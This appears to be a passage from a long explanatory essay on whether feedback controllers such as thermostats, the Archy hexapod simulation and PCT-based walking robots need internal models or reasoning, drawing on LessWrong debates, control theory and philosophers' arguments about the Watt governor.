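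*When Dependence Disappears* describes a second way that a causal relation can go undetected. In its simplified example, predators hold back the growth of their prey in one phase of an ecological cycle, and the relation changes sign in the other. If the phases last equally long, the two variables look almost unrelated in the pooled data. The manuscript concedes that exact independence will be rare in such systems, but argues that a very weak correlation causes the same problem in a finite sample. The same applies to Kennaway's correlation of 0.043 between perception and disturbance. Because it is above zero, the two strictly satisfy Faithfulness, but a researcher with 1,000 seconds of data would have no good reason to think so.

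### Does the perception carry information about the disturbance?

Since the early 1990s, PCT researchers had been arguing on an email list about a related question, whether a controller's perception carries information about the disturbance. It seems that it must, because the controller's output mirrors the disturbance, and the disturbance can affect the output only through the perception. But in a good controller the perception hardly changes, so it is hard to see where the information could be.

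Martin Taylor, a research psychologist at Canada's defence department, was the main advocate of information theory on the list. Taylor (1992) told Powers he could use it to show that the structure of PCT was at least feasible, although he expected it to predict the same behaviour as Powers's simulations. Marken thought this added nothing to PCT, since Powers had built realistic simulations without information theory. Taylor also accepted that little of a disturbance appears in the perception. In *Perceptual Control and Human Data Fusion* (1993), he wrote that its effects are seen "only momentarily in the perception", because the actions almost cancel them.

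Information theory measures, in bits, how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. For variables with bell-shaped distributions, like those in Kennaway's simulation, a correlation of ρ corresponds to −½ log₂(1 − ρ²) bits. The perception's correlation with the disturbance was 0.043, so a single reading of the perception gives about a thousandth of a bit about the present level of the disturbance. A single reading of the output gives about four and a half bits.

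With the reference fixed, the output depends only on its starting value and the past readings of the perception, so it must have got those bits from the readings. Processing can't add information that the readings lacked, so their history must carry at least four and a half bits about the disturbance, even though the latest reading carries almost none. Each tiny deviation reflects how fast the disturbance is changing, and the controller adds the deviations up. Taylor was right in this sense, and the near-zero correlation is no evidence against him because it compares only simultaneous readings. For the cart, a single steady reading is enough, since a position of 19.6 means that the belt is running at 4 centimetres a second.

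However, an engineer can work out the belt's speed from the cart's position only by knowing k for the wheels. The same position would mean a belt speed of 8 centimetres a second with k = 4, and 2 centimetres a second with k = 1. The controller has no value for k and never works out the speed, but it still holds the cart near the mark.

Taylor's own definition makes it doubtful that the information reaches the controller. In his message to Powers, he argued that the information in a signal depends on the probabilities the receiver assigns to it beforehand, and he took the receiver to be the control system itself. A person may well have expectations about a signal, but the controller on the cart subtracts one number from another and multiplies the result by five, and none of those numbers is a probability. Taylor was still working on the subject thirty years later, and *Powers of Perceptual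 Control* (Taylor, 2023) includes a chapter on uncertainty and information in perception.

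## How much can a machine do with simple controllers alone?

The cart on the treadmill has one motor and one quantity to control, but a walking animal has dozens of joints, and moving any one of them shifts the load on the others. If simple controllers worked only in isolation, Kennaway's argument would apply to little beyond devices like thermostats. In *Control of a multi-legged robot based on hierarchical PCT*, Kennaway (1999) tried them on a harder problem, a simulated six-legged robot called Archy.

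### Twenty-four controllers

Archy looks roughly like a stick insect. Each of its six legs has an elbow that opens and closes, and a shoulder that moves up and down (pitch) and forwards and back (yaw). That makes 18 joint movements, each with its own PID controller. The controller's perception is the speed at which the joint turns, and its output is a torque, or twisting force, on the joint. All 18 controllers use the same constants, and by default the integral term is zero.

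With only these controllers running and their references at zero, Archy sinks slowly to the ground. Holding up the body takes torque, and a proportional rule produces torque only when there is an error, which here is the slow bending of the joints.

Six more controllers, one level up, keep the body in place. They control its height, its forward and sideways position, its heading, its pitch (nose up or down) and its roll (tilt to one side). None of them drives a motor. Their six outputs set the 18 joint references through a fixed table of 1, 0 and −1:

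| Body controller | Shoulder pitch | Elbow | Shoulder yaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height | −1 in all legs | 1 in all legs | 0 |
| Forwards | 0 | 0 | 1 on the left, −1 on the right |
| Rightwards | 0 | 1 on the left, −1 on the right | 0 |
| Heading | 0 | 1 front left and rear right, −1 front right and rear left, 0 in the middle | 0 |
| Pitch | −1 front, 1 rear, 0 middle | 1 front, −1 rear, 0 middle | 0 |
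| Roll | −1 on the left, 1 on the right | 1 on the left, −1 on the right | 0 |

If the body is too low, the height controller swings all six shoulders down and opens all six elbows, which pushes the body up. The pitch controller does the same with the front legs and the opposite with the rear ones.

When several controllers act on one joint, their contributions add up. Suppose the height controller's output is 0.3, the roll controller's is −0.1 and the other four are at zero. Each left elbow then has a reference of 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 radians a second, and each right elbow has 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4. The body rises, and its right side rises faster.

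Five of the six body controllers act on the front elbows, so they constantly interfere with one another. Nothing in Archy calculates how their corrections will combine. Each controller treats the effects of the other five as disturbances and corrects for them as it would for a push. The controllers could easily have ended up in conflict, as happens when a driver brakes against a cruise control that won't disengage and both are acting on a single speed. Archy can usually avoid this because its controllers have six different variables and 18 joints, so some posture can usually satisfy them all. This doesn't settle whether the table amounts to a hidden model of the body.

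Kennaway applied random and oscillating forces and torques to Archy's simulated body, with little visible effect. He had to add a display of the forces to show that the legs were pushing back harder as the disturbance grew. When he switched off the height controller during a downward push, Archy dropped to the ground, then rose to its old position when he switched the controller back on. With some legs disabled, Archy could still hold its body in place against pushes, though less well, as long as it had enough legs to balance on. Versions with four, eight and ten legs also worked.

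These were only demonstrations. Kennaway gave no figures for how hard the pushes were or how far the body moved, and he didn't try any other kind of controller on the same body.

### Walking and climbing stairs

Archy walks with the help of a script. At regular intervals the script lifts the front pair of legs, swings them forwards and puts them down, then does the same with the middle and rear pairs. The forwards controller, not the script, moves the body. Its perception is the body's position relative to the average position of the feet.

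If the two front feet land 9 centimetres further forward, the average position of all six feet moves forward by 3 centimetres, leaving the body 3 centimetres behind its reference. The controller corrects this by swinging all six legs backwards, and because the feet are on the ground, the body moves forward. Once the other two pairs have also stepped, Archy has advanced 9 centimetres. It turns in a similar way. The script swings the feet round, and the heading controller brings the body into line with them.

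Rough ground and rounding errors make Archy wander off a straight path, so Kennaway added a landmark and sensors for its direction and distance. Two more controllers use the sensors to choose a script: a left turn if the landmark is to the left, a right turn if it is to the right or out of sight, walking if it is far ahead, and stopping if it is near. When the landmark was on the far side of a short staircase, Archy walked up the stairs and down the other side.

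Archy has no sensor that detects the stairs in advance. A leg that swings high enough comes down on a step instead of the floor. This tilts the plane that best fits the six feet, and the pitch controller tilts the body to match, while the height controller keeps the body at the right distance from whatever is directly below. The stairs affect Archy much as an open window affects a thermostat, by changing perceptions that it already controls. Archy could not detect beforehand that a step was too high for its legs to clear.

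An earlier version of Archy couldn't climb the stairs because it controlled pitch and roll relative to gravity. This kept its body level, but a vehicle of this shape can climb stairs only if its body tilts with them. Kennaway worked this out and redefined the two perceptions relative to the feet. He also set the gains, guessing them from physical intuition and then adjusting them by trial and error. Archy had no means of adapting, so it could do neither for itself.

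Archy is much better evidence about standing than about walking, because stepping is the weakest part of the simulation. The legs had no mass, and a raised leg jumped instantly to its new position without involving the joint controllers. A real robot has to swing a heavy leg forwards and stop it in the right place while the other legs hold the body up.

Kennaway also overstated his case when he wrote that Archy "has no model of its surroundings or itself". Ten years later, he described a newer version with 44 proportional controllers on LessWrong, and granted that it had a model of its own geometry. It calculated where its feet were from its joint angles and the stored lengths of its limbs. That is a model by Kennaway's own definition, because the stored numbers relate to one another as the parts of the leg do. The original Archy could do without this calculation only because the simulation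 supplied the position of the body relative to the feet. A physical copy would probably have had to calculate it too. But neither version represented the terrain ahead, the forces pushing on it or its own weight, and this is the more surprising part of the claim.

### A robot on real rocks

Kennaway accepted that only a physical robot could show for certain that the design worked. Abbott's *Hexapod Robot Project* describes an attempt to build one with Archy's control scheme. By August 2002, the attempt had produced a single working leg.

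Barter and Yin (2021), in *Achieving natural behavior in a robot using neurally inspired hierarchical perceptual control*, got much further with a four-legged robot at Duke University. It weighs 7.8 kilograms, has 12 motorised joints and cost less than $3,000 in parts. Its controllers form four levels:

1. the torque at each joint
2. the speed at which each joint turns
3. the position and tilt of the trunk, and the position of each foot
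4. the direction and distance of a target.

As in Archy, each level sets the references for the level below, and only the lowest level drives the motors. The robot has no camera. It tracks its position by adding up its own movements, and the experimenter gives it the positions of its targets.

The machine's legs have to travel through the air like an animal's. A component called a burst generator disconnects a leg from the trunk controllers, connects it to the foot controllers, and raises and then lowers the reference for the foot's height. When a sensor in the foot detects the ground, the leg goes back to supporting the trunk. The legs step in diagonal pairs, and the next pair starts only when both feet of the previous pair have landed.

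When Barter and Yin stood the robot on a platform and tipped it unpredictably, the trunk stayed close to its reference angle. They also had the robot step on the spot and periodically switched off its pitch controller. Each time, its own steps made the body drift out of position until Barter and Yin switched the controller back on.

In the main test, the robot had to reach a series of targets across loose rocks and piled rocks. It fell in 7 of 48 sessions on one terrain and 3 of 25 on the other. Four of the ten falls happened because a foot got stuck, and the other six because the trunk moved too fast for the feet to catch it. That is respectable for a robot that couldn't see the rocks and had no training on them. But it walked at only about 8 centimetres a second, lifted its feet about 2 centimetres, and got worse quickly on slopes steeper than 15 degrees or steps higher than 2 centimetres.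 Barter and Yin blame the cheap motors, which is plausible, but confirming it would require better ones. Their measurements of trunk steadiness also come only from sessions without a fall, which makes the control look somewhat better than it was.

Barter and Yin say that the robot needs no internal model of its body and doesn't compute forward or inverse kinematics. Forward kinematics means working out where a foot is from the joint angles, and inverse kinematics means working out which joint angles would put it in a given place. Yet their methods section describes both. The robot uses trigonometry and the known lengths of its leg segments to locate its feet. Another component takes the current posture, shifts it in the direction that would reduce the error, and calculates the change in joint angles that this requires. Barter and Yin call this second calculation useful but not essential.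 The forward calculation is harder to do without, because most of the third level's perceptions depend on it. So this robot, like the later Archy, has a model of its own skeleton but not of the ground.

### A comparison on two wheels

*Implementation of a Perceptual Controller for an Inverted Pendulum Robot* (Johnson, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) compares a perceptual controller with a rival method, which neither Kennaway nor Barter and Yin did with their robots. Its robot is simpler than theirs, a Lego machine that balances upright on two wheels. To move forwards, it first has to lean forwards by rolling its wheels back a little. The perceptual controller, which Johnson and colleagues adapted from one by Powers and Kennaway, handles this with four stacked loops. The first compares the position of the robot's top with a reference position and sets a target speed for the top. The second turns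 the error in that speed into a target lean, the third turns the error in lean into a target speed for the wheels, and the fourth drives the motors.

The main comparison was with a linear quadratic regulator (LQR), a standard method in control engineering. The designer writes equations for the machine's motion and chooses how heavily to penalise errors and effort, and a computer finds the gains that minimise the total penalty. On the physical robot, Johnson and colleagues also tried a proportional controller whose gains they set by hand.

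In simulation, a push of 5 newtons for a second and a half hardly moved the machine under the perceptual controller, while under LQR the machine took nearly six seconds to settle. LQR was quicker to reach a new position. On the physical robot, the perceptual controller kept the tilt within about 2 degrees, while the other two controllers let it swing by about 5 degrees. Another team had previously got LQR down to about 3 degrees on a similar robot, so the version of LQR in this test was probably not the best available.

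The perceptual controller also recovered from shoves that moved the robot more than 15 centimetres, although it took over 25 seconds to settle after the last one. Johnson and colleagues ran this test on the perceptual controller alone because they couldn't repeat a shove exactly. They report, however, that the other two controllers went into large oscillations after disturbances of a similar size. They had tuned all three by hand, which they say rules out any definite conclusion about which method is better.

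Even a clear win for the perceptual controller would be weak evidence about whether controllers need models. An LQR designer uses a model, but the finished controller just multiplies four measurements by four fixed gains and adds the results, so it contains no more of a model than the perceptual controller does. If all four loops in the stack were purely proportional, substituting each equation into the next would give much the same kind of weighted sum. The important difference is that the second loop accumulates past error, up to a limit, like the integral term in a PID controller. The perceptual controller's advantage may come more from this accumulation than from the stacking.

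### Brooks's layers

The only similar approach Kennaway knew of in 1999 was the subsumption architecture, which the roboticist Rodney Brooks introduced at MIT in 1986. Brooks also built complex behaviour from layers of simple controllers, without a central model or planner. In *Intelligence Without Reason* (1991), he argued that the design of computers had pushed AI research towards a picture of thought completely different from intelligence in living things.

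In subsumption, a higher layer may override the layer below and drive the motors itself, whereas in PCT it may only change the lower layer's references. A joint controller that is given a new reference still resists when something pushes the robot. One whose output has been overridden has no effect, so the higher layer has to deal with the push as well as its own task.

This is a good reason to prefer Powers's arrangement, but it doesn't separate the two approaches completely. Brooks left the connections up to the designer, who could wire the layers as Powers did. And the walking robots built on PCT don't follow its rule strictly. Archy's script moves the raised legs without going through the joint controllers, and Barter and Yin's burst generators switch each leg between two sets of controllers, much as a higher layer in subsumption might. Abbott hoped in 2002 to compare his hexapod with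 Brooks's machines, but he had built only one of its six legs.

### How these robots compare with others

Other researchers have made robots walk or run with simple controllers and without Powers's theory. Schilling, Hoinville and colleagues (2013) review Walknet, a network based on studies of stick insects that has no central controller for the legs and has controlled several six-legged robots. Malchano (2003), in *Biologically-Plausible Six-Legged Running*, made a simulated hexapod with 12 joints run at 1.4 metres a second, using a few feedback loops with 13 hand-tuned parameters. Together with Archy and the Duke robot, these machines are strong evidence that simple controllers can coordinate a dozen or more joints that disturb one another, without a map of the ground or a forecast of the next push. Walknet and Malchano's hexapod also suggest that this success comes from feedback in general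 rather than from PCT specifically.

The case that such controllers match the best available methods is weak. The only direct comparison used a two-wheeled toy and hand-tuned alternatives. *Hierarchical learning control for autonomous robots inspired by central nervous system* (2024) allows a less direct comparison. It describes a hexapod that learned to walk by trial and error in simulation and could cross a gap with a front, middle or hind leg disabled. Kennaway reported only that Archy could hold its body steady with legs missing.

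*A Simple and Robust Hierarchical Control System for a Walking Robot* (Kennaway, 2004) suggested that Powers's architecture might be widely useful in robotics, but most roboticists have used other approaches. *Walking on Rough Terrain with Any Number of Legs* (Chen, Wang and Revzen, 2026) lists the current strategies for robots with six or more legs, none of which is PCT: large machine-learning models, networks that generate a rhythm, and fixed patterns of movement that the robot's mechanics keep stable.

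Fast feedback loops are still standard at the lowest level of a robot's control system. According to *Physical AI* (2026), the loops that run the motors and joints respond in milliseconds or less. Above them, whole-body controllers take tens of milliseconds to balance the forces between limbs, and planners take seconds or minutes. Powers would have replaced the planners with more feedback controllers. His proposal remains open, since *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) calls the design of a hierarchy for both planning and control an unsolved problem in robotics. But neither Archy nor Barter and Yin's robot tests it much. Archy's highest level chose between five scripts, and the highest level of Barter and Yin's robot moved it to whatever position the experimenter had set.

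## Is there a model hidden in the controller's design?

Kennaway's critics on LessWrong mostly accepted his description of what is inside a thermostat, but many still insisted that the thermostat has a model of the room. The same dispute could arise over Archy's table of ones and minus ones, and philosophers have argued about a version of it since the 1990s, using the governor on a steam engine.

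### Four definitions and three devices

Each definition of "model" can be tried on the same three devices: a thermometer on the living-room wall, a thermostat that switches the boiler on at 20 degrees and off at 21, and a heating controller with a model block. The model block is a separate part that calculates how warm the room will be in an hour. Textbooks on model-based control draw it as a box labelled "model", with the same inputs and outputs as the plant.

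Kennaway's definition of a model requires signals inside the controller that relate to one another as the corresponding quantities outside do. He argued that this is what people ordinarily mean by "model". A scaled-down wing in a wind tunnel is a model of a full-sized wing, and a fruit fly in a laboratory is a model of other animals, but a keycard is not a model of the doors it opens. By this standard, only the controller with the model block has a model. Kennaway conceded that people can call the bend in the metal strip a model of the temperature, but he considered it a trivial one, with a single variable and no other structure.

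SilasBarta, a regular on the forum, proposed a much broader definition, on which a controller has a model of its environment if there is mutual information between the two. For two variables X and Y, this is

I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) log₂[p(x,y) / (p(x)p(y))]

where the sum runs over every pair of values. The result is zero if the variables are independent. Suppose the room is equally likely to be at any whole number of degrees from 14 to 21. An accurate thermometer then carries 3 bits about the temperature, because its reading picks out one of eight possibilities. A switch that is closed up to 17 degrees and open from 18 carries 1 bit. All three devices therefore have models, but so does a puddle that freezes on cold nights. And because the formula treats X and Y alike, the room has a model of the thermometer.

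The definition also has the odd consequence that a thermostat can lose its model of the room by controlling the temperature well. If it keeps the room between 20 and 21 degrees all winter, a reading that shows only whole degrees never changes, so it carries no information about the room's temperature. SilasBarta could answer that the thermostat still has a model of the weather, since the boiler runs longer on cold days.

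In a later discussion, another reader suggested that a model might be a part of a system whose state correlates better with the future than with the present. A thermometer fails this test because it lags slightly behind the room, but a thermostat's switch passes. Suppose the room warms and cools at the same steady rate. At any temperature between 20 and 21 degrees, the switch is as likely to be on as off, so its correlation with the present temperature is zero. A quarter of a cycle later, the room will average 20.75 degrees if the switch was on and 20.25 if it was off, which gives a correlation of 0.87. But the switch passes only because it causes the warming. A kettle's switch passes for the same reason, and few people would call it a model of the water's temperature.

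Finally, some critics said that the thermostat has an implicit model, meaning that it behaves as a system using a model would. One of them cited a result from control theory for a standard class of problems, in which the controlled system is linear, the disturbances are normally distributed and the penalty grows with the square of the error. For these problems, the ideal Bayesian reasoner and a suitable linear controller produce exactly the same output. A thermometer takes no action, so it has no behaviour for an implicit model to explain.

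| Definition of a model | Thermometer | Thermostat | Controller with a model block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signals related as the things outside are | Only trivially | Only trivially | Yes |
| Mutual information with the environment | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A state that correlates better with the future than with the present | No | Yes | Yes |
| Behaviour as if it used a model | No | Yes | Yes |

### Two carts with the same rule

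The cart on the treadmill shows why the idea of an implicit model is tempting. Its rule was o = 5(r − p), and each volt drove it forwards at 2 centimetres a second. Now suppose somebody builds another cart that makes forecasts. It stores the number 2 for its wheels, and calculates that a voltage of o will move it 0.2·o centimetres in the next tenth of a second. It then chooses the voltage that will bring it to the mark in that time:

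p + 0.2·o = r, so o = 5(r − p)

The plain cart always applies the same voltage as the forecasting cart, so an outside observer could not tell them apart. If a line of algebra turns one cart's control rule into the other's, it seems arbitrary to say that only the forecasting cart has a model.

Describing a controller's implicit assumptions can also help an engineer find a fault. Both carts stop 0.4 centimetres short of the mark. The forecasting cart does so because its forecast leaves out the belt, which carries the cart back 0.4 centimetres every tenth of a second. The plain cart makes no forecast, but it behaves as though the belt were standing still. An engineer who notices this will know to add an integral term. Similarly, if the belt stops and the mark moves forwards at 3 centimetres a second, both carts will trail it by 0.3 centimetres, as though the mark were going to stay where it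 was. Even Kennaway's robot, Archy, needed this kind of diagnosis. The early version that couldn't climb stairs behaved as though the ground were always level.

Kennaway replied that an "implicit" model, in this context, is indistinguishable from no model. He didn't think that designing a device to suit its surroundings made it a model of them, any more than a hammer is a model of a nail.

The carts support him in one respect. Wheels that move the cart 2 centimetres a second per volt and a forecast a tenth of a second ahead give a gain of 5, but so do wheels twice as large and a forecast a twentieth of a second ahead, so nobody can work out the size of the wheels from the gain. The critic who cited the result from control theory had similarly admitted that a linear controller can be the best one for several different problems. You therefore have to assume how the reference will behave and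 how heavily errors are penalised before you can infer the controller's implicit model of the plant. With the forecasting cart, an engineer can find the 2 in its memory without making such assumptions, and change it to 4 after fitting larger wheels.

An implicit assumption is therefore best understood as a fact about which environments a controller works well in. That fact is useful, and Kennaway dismissed it too quickly, but it doesn't imply that any part of the controller represents the assumption.

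### Is Kennaway's definition too vague?

Some critics pointed to the thermostat's temperature reading as its model. Kennaway answered that a thermometer has the same trivial model of the temperature, but only the thermostat controls the temperature. In his view, the rule connecting the reading to the boiler explains the control, and this rule doesn't correspond to anything in the room. His argument shows that having a reading isn't enough for control, but the thermostat would fail without one, so the reading is still part of the explanation.

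Other critics objected that Kennaway's own definition depended entirely on the word "corresponding", since under a suitable interpretation even a rock corresponds to the universe. One asked what anyone would expect to observe differently after accepting that thermostats have no models. SilasBarta added that real models are never perfect copies, and that mutual information allows for this while an exact match of structure doesn't.

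A more sympathetic reader gave the best answer to the question about observation. Before reading Kennaway, he had expected to find a computer inside any mechanism that behaved in a complex and apparently purposeful way, but he no longer did. As a more precise test, he suggested checking whether the device contains independent parts that vary with independent things outside it. The heating controller with the model block passes, because its signals for the indoor temperature, the outdoor temperature and the boiler's heat can each change without the others. The thermostat fails, because it has only one signal for the state of the room. The test is still somewhat vague, but it distinguishes the three devices, and a competent engineer could apply it by opening them and measuring their signals.

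Kennaway did not object to the idea of mutual information, only to giving it another name. He said that to change his mind, someone would have to rebuild control theory around mutual information and show that the new theory produced controllers at least as good as those engineers already make.

### Archy's table

Kennaway's claim that controllers contain no model is harder to defend for Archy's table of 1, 0 and −1 than for a thermostat. He said of a later version of the robot that its 44 gains "are not a model, they merely work". That is plausible, because a single gain has no structure to match anything. But the table has 108 entries, one for each pairing of a body controller with a joint, and their arrangement follows the layout of the body. For example, the entries for moving right have opposite signs for the left and right elbows, because one has to open while the other closes.

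The six outputs of the body controllers specify desired movements of the body, and the 18 references specify desired movements of the joints. The table relates these signals to one another roughly as Archy's skeleton relates the actual movements. The directions are right, but the exact amounts are left out. The table therefore appears to meet Kennaway's definition, if crudely.

Kennaway could object that Archy never uses the table to work out what its body will do. But an engineer could use it to predict which way Archy will tip when certain joints move, and his definition doesn't require the robot to make the prediction itself. He could also compare the table to the keycard, which fits its doors without being a model of them. A metal key would be a closer comparison, because the depths of its cuts match the lengths of the pins in the lock. It isn't obvious that his definition excludes a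 key.

SilasBarta's definition doesn't settle the matter either. Mutual information measures how two things vary together, and neither the table nor the skeleton varies. To find any mutual information between them, you would have to imagine all the robots that Kennaway might have built, each with the table he would have given it.

Archy probably contains a rough model of how its joints move its body, although Kennaway denied in 1999 that it had any model of itself.

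### The steam governor

In 1995 the philosopher Tim van Gelder used the Watt governor to argue against the idea that the mind is a computer. He compared the real device, in which spinning arms work the steam valve, with an imaginary computational governor that would measure the engine's speed, compare it with the desired speed, measure the steam pressure, calculate a new valve position, move the valve and start again. Watt's governor does the job without these steps. Van Gelder thought that representation, computation, step-by-step operation and division into specialised sub-units tend to occur together. *Representation in Dynamical Systems* (2021) recounts that he began by arguing against representation. The obvious candidate for a representation in Watt's governor was the angle of the arms, which seems to represent the engine's speed.

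Van Gelder argued that calling the angle of the governor's arms a representation has no explanatory value, since the usual explanations never use the word. William Bechtel, in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations*, replied that these explanations omit the word because the point is too obvious to mention. The flywheel's speed can't move a valve directly, so Watt added arms that turn the speed into an angle, which a mechanical linkage can use. Someone who didn't understand the governor would need to learn this first.

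Both philosophers accepted that a correlation between angle and speed isn't enough to make one represent the other. Bechtel also requires a user, something that relies on the angle as a stand-in for the speed, and he gives this role to the valve. This requirement also helps him answer van Gelder's complaint that the arms lag behind the engine whenever its speed changes. If a representation depends on how something uses it, it can be late or wrong and still be a representation. Bechtel takes an example from the philosopher Ruth Millikan, in which a radiation leak detector has only ever given false alarms, but its alarms still represent leaks.

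Van Gelder considered his last argument the deepest. The arm angle and the engine speed continuously determine each other, and he thought this relationship too subtle for the notion of representation to capture. Bechtel saw no reason why one thing can't stand in for another while also affecting it. He seems right, since the speed reading in a cruise control affects the car's speed through the throttle and is still a reading of that speed. *Oh crap. Re-thinking van Gelder (A purple peril)* (2015), a blog post by an admirer of van Gelder's argument, conceded that Bechtel may have been convincing on one point.

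But Bechtel calls the arm angle a very low-level representation, and says that a system needs stand-ins only for whatever guides its behaviour, not a complete model of its surroundings. Kennaway concedes much the same when he says that the bend in a thermostat's strip is a trivial model of the temperature.

Baltieri, Buckley and Bruineberg (2020), in *Predictions in the eye of the beholder*, wrote out a full model for the governor. They used active inference, a theory from neuroscience that treats both perception and action as ways of reducing errors in prediction. They imagined the governor as an agent that observes the arm angle, ψ, and assumes that

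ψ = x + z

x′ = −α(x − ψ₀) + w

Here x is a hidden state of the engine, x′ is its rate of change, and ψ₀ is the angle at which the arms settle under the present load. The constant α sets how fast x returns to ψ₀, and z and w are random noise. If α is very large, the agent's estimate of x goes almost immediately to ψ₀ and stays there. The only remaining error is ψ − ψ₀, and the agent changes its action at a rate proportional to this error. With suitable constants, this gives the standard equation for how the engine's speed changes near equilibrium.

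The governor therefore behaves as if it were making predictions and correcting them, but Baltieri and colleagues call it a category mistake to look for their model inside the governor. The noise terms and the large value of α express an observer's uncertainty and assumptions, and no part of the machine corresponds to them. They note that one could equally treat the engine as the agent and the governor as its environment. Their derivation is the clearest case of a device that has an implicit model but no part that Kennaway would call a model. It also suggests that implicit models are easy to find, since, as Baltieri and colleagues point out, almost any system can be treated the same way.

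*A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* (2022) describes this as the difference between being a model and having one. To an outside observer, the governor can be a model of its environment. A brain that predicts what it will sense, and draws inferences from the errors, would have a model. As a practical test, the commentary suggests asking whether the hypothesis that a system has a model leads to predictions that nobody would have made without it.

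*When does a control system compute?* (Horsman, Stepney and colleagues, 2026) returns to van Gelder's original question and argues that every control system computes, including the governor and a thermostat with a metal strip. For a system to compute, its physical states must represent abstract quantities, its physical changes must match a calculation to within some tolerable error, and the calculation must serve some entity. In the governor, the arms raise and lower a collar whose height represents the engine's speed, and the valve responds to the distance between the collar and a preset height. The lag that troubled van Gelder is the time the calculation takes. The calculation serves the engine, as a proxy for the engineer who designed the system.

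If Horsman and colleagues are right, the governor was a bad example for van Gelder to choose, but Kennaway could still be right. The computation they find is a subtraction followed by a conversion of the result into a valve position, and they say it is "not some simulation of the entire plant evolution". A governor can do this without containing a model in Kennaway's sense.

### What opening the device would settle

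Much of this dispute is about the meaning of the word "model". Kennaway and SilasBarta would agree on how a thermostat works, and Bechtel and van Gelder would agree on how a governor works. SilasBarta accepted what he took to be the substance of Kennaway's claim, that a controller needs to model much less of its environment than people tend to think. People can choose whether to call a temperature reading or an arm angle a model, as long as they don't then treat the label as evidence that the controller makes forecasts.

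The disagreement becomes factual when someone claims that a particular controller contains a forecast or a stored description of the plant. An engineer who opened the forecasting cart on the moving belt would find a signal for a position of 20 centimetres while the cart stood at 19.6. Changing the stored 2 to a 1 would double the voltage for any given error. The plain cart has neither the signal nor the number, and the same is true of an old thermostat, a simple cruise control and Watt's governor, so Kennaway is right about these devices.

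Determining whether an animal contains a model is harder. An experimenter can detect a model from behaviour alone if it makes the animal do something that no simple feedback rule would. A model like the forecasting cart's would not show in the animal's behaviour, so the experimenter would need recordings from inside the nervous system to find it.

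## Is the controller's success owed to reasoning somewhere else?

Even if an old thermostat contains neither a model nor any reasoning, somebody had to choose its rule. Some of Kennaway's critics therefore denied that it succeeds without reasoning, and attributed its success to its designer's reasoning.

### The designer's reasoning

One reader argued that the controller's success is owed to reasoning somewhere else. Suppose you work out how to reach a goal and give instructions to someone who follows them blindly. If the follower succeeds, the success is owed to your reasoning. The same is true if you work out simple rules that succeed in many situations and the follower applies them without knowing why they work. It is still true if a machine applies those rules instead. A thermostat is such a machine, so the reader called its success indirectly rational.

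Kennaway replied that a finished controller's operation is "screened off" from the reasoning that produced it. In probability theory, A screens off B from C if learning B doesn't change the probability of C once you know A. Someone who knows exactly how a thermostat is wired and what room it is in can predict how well it will work, and reading the designer's notes won't improve the prediction. If a child happened to join the same parts in the same way, the result would keep the room just as warm.

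The reader answered that this proves too much, because people often reason once, remember the answer and act on it whenever the same situation comes up. A commuter who once compared the routes to work might take the best one every morning without thinking. The habit screens off the original comparison, so by Kennaway's argument the commuter's punctuality would be arational too.

Kennaway could accept that conclusion, since the commuter doesn't weigh reasons on an ordinary morning. The habit still differs from a thermostat's rule because the commuter can compare the routes again if a road closes. The reader conceded that a designer's reasoning doesn't give an installed thermostat new rules.

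When another participant suggested that they disagreed only about a word, the critic restated the argument without that word. The controllers we see around us suit their surroundings because a designer, or something else that processes evidence, made them that way. This explains why they usually work, although most possible controllers wouldn't, and why they can work without processing further evidence about their surroundings. Kennaway didn't dispute this as history, but he said it didn't explain how the controllers operate.

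They were answering different questions. You can explain how a particular thermostat keeps a room warm by describing its metal strip and the boiler, but you have to mention designers to explain why nearly all the thermostats in the shops work.

The cart on the treadmill shows roughly how much information a designer contributes. If people wired such carts at random, half would drive away from the mark, so getting the sign right takes one bit. If the designer chooses from eight gains, of which two are accurate enough, picking one of those two takes two more bits. Yudkowsky's argument about belief applies to these three bits, which had to come from evidence unless the designer was lucky. But the cart can then cancel thousands of changes in the belt's speed that its designer knew nothing about, using information about each change from its sensor.

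### Evolution as the designer

Kennaway thought the distinction between how a controller came to exist and how it works mattered most for the controllers in an animal's body, which no person designed. Mammals regulate their body temperature because doing so helped their ancestors reproduce, but that history doesn't explain how they do it.

The critic replied that evolution is itself a crude way of processing evidence, and the mathematics gives this some support. Suppose that 1 percent of a population of bacteria have a control loop that lets them leave twice as many descendants as the rest. In each generation,

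new share = old share × reproductive rate / average reproductive rate

Bayesian updating has the same form, with probability replacing the share and the likelihood of the evidence replacing the reproductive rate. The bacteria's share rises from 1 percent to 1.98 percent in one generation. A reasoner who gives a hypothesis a probability of 1 percent, then sees evidence that is twice as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false, also moves to 1.98 percent. After ten generations, or ten such pieces of evidence, both reach 91 percent. Baltieri and colleagues cite work that extends the comparison by likening adaptation to a reasoner's choice between whole models of the data.

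Kennaway had already written that Bayesian analyses of evolution wouldn't surprise him. The critic admitted that evolution wastes a great deal of evidence. A useful mutation can disappear because a predator eats its first carrier, and evolution can't copy the mutation into a hundred animals to test whether it helps. Another reader estimated that selection gathers only about one bit per individual per generation, because each individual can be selected or die only once.

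Evolution also contains no beliefs, which matters more to Kennaway's claim. The share of bacteria with the control loop is only a fact about the population, and nobody consults it before deciding what to do. Evolution follows the same equation as Bayesian updating, so one can call it reasoning, but "reasoning" in that sense doesn't imply the beliefs and inferences that Kennaway said controllers do without.

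The critic's argument also has the awkward consequence that human reasoning deserves no credit for thermostats. If credit for a mechanism's success always belongs to whatever produced the mechanism, then credit for the designer's successes belongs to evolution, which produced the designer's brain.

### Learners who tune themselves

People who learn a skill are a harder case for Kennaway, because the tuning happens in the same person as the control. One reader, who helped to teach sailing, said that some beginners move the tiller too little and stay off course, while others move it too much, overshoot, and then overcorrect. Telling them to approach the course without overshooting was useless, because they already knew they wanted to do that. The reader instead told them when to pull the tiller and when to centre it, and had them watch what the boat did. After a few repetitions they could do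 it themselves. Beginners learned best in small boats, which respond quickly and so provide evidence sooner.

In control terms, the timid pupils' gain is too low, and the aggressive pupils' gain is too high for a boat that responds late. The reader concluded that human steering works only because people calibrate it with evidence, a process that Bayesian reasoning idealises. Somebody objected that thermostats never learn from experience. That is true, but Kennaway had extended his argument to people, so he needs to explain how they can find the right gain without reasoning.

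### Tuning by random change

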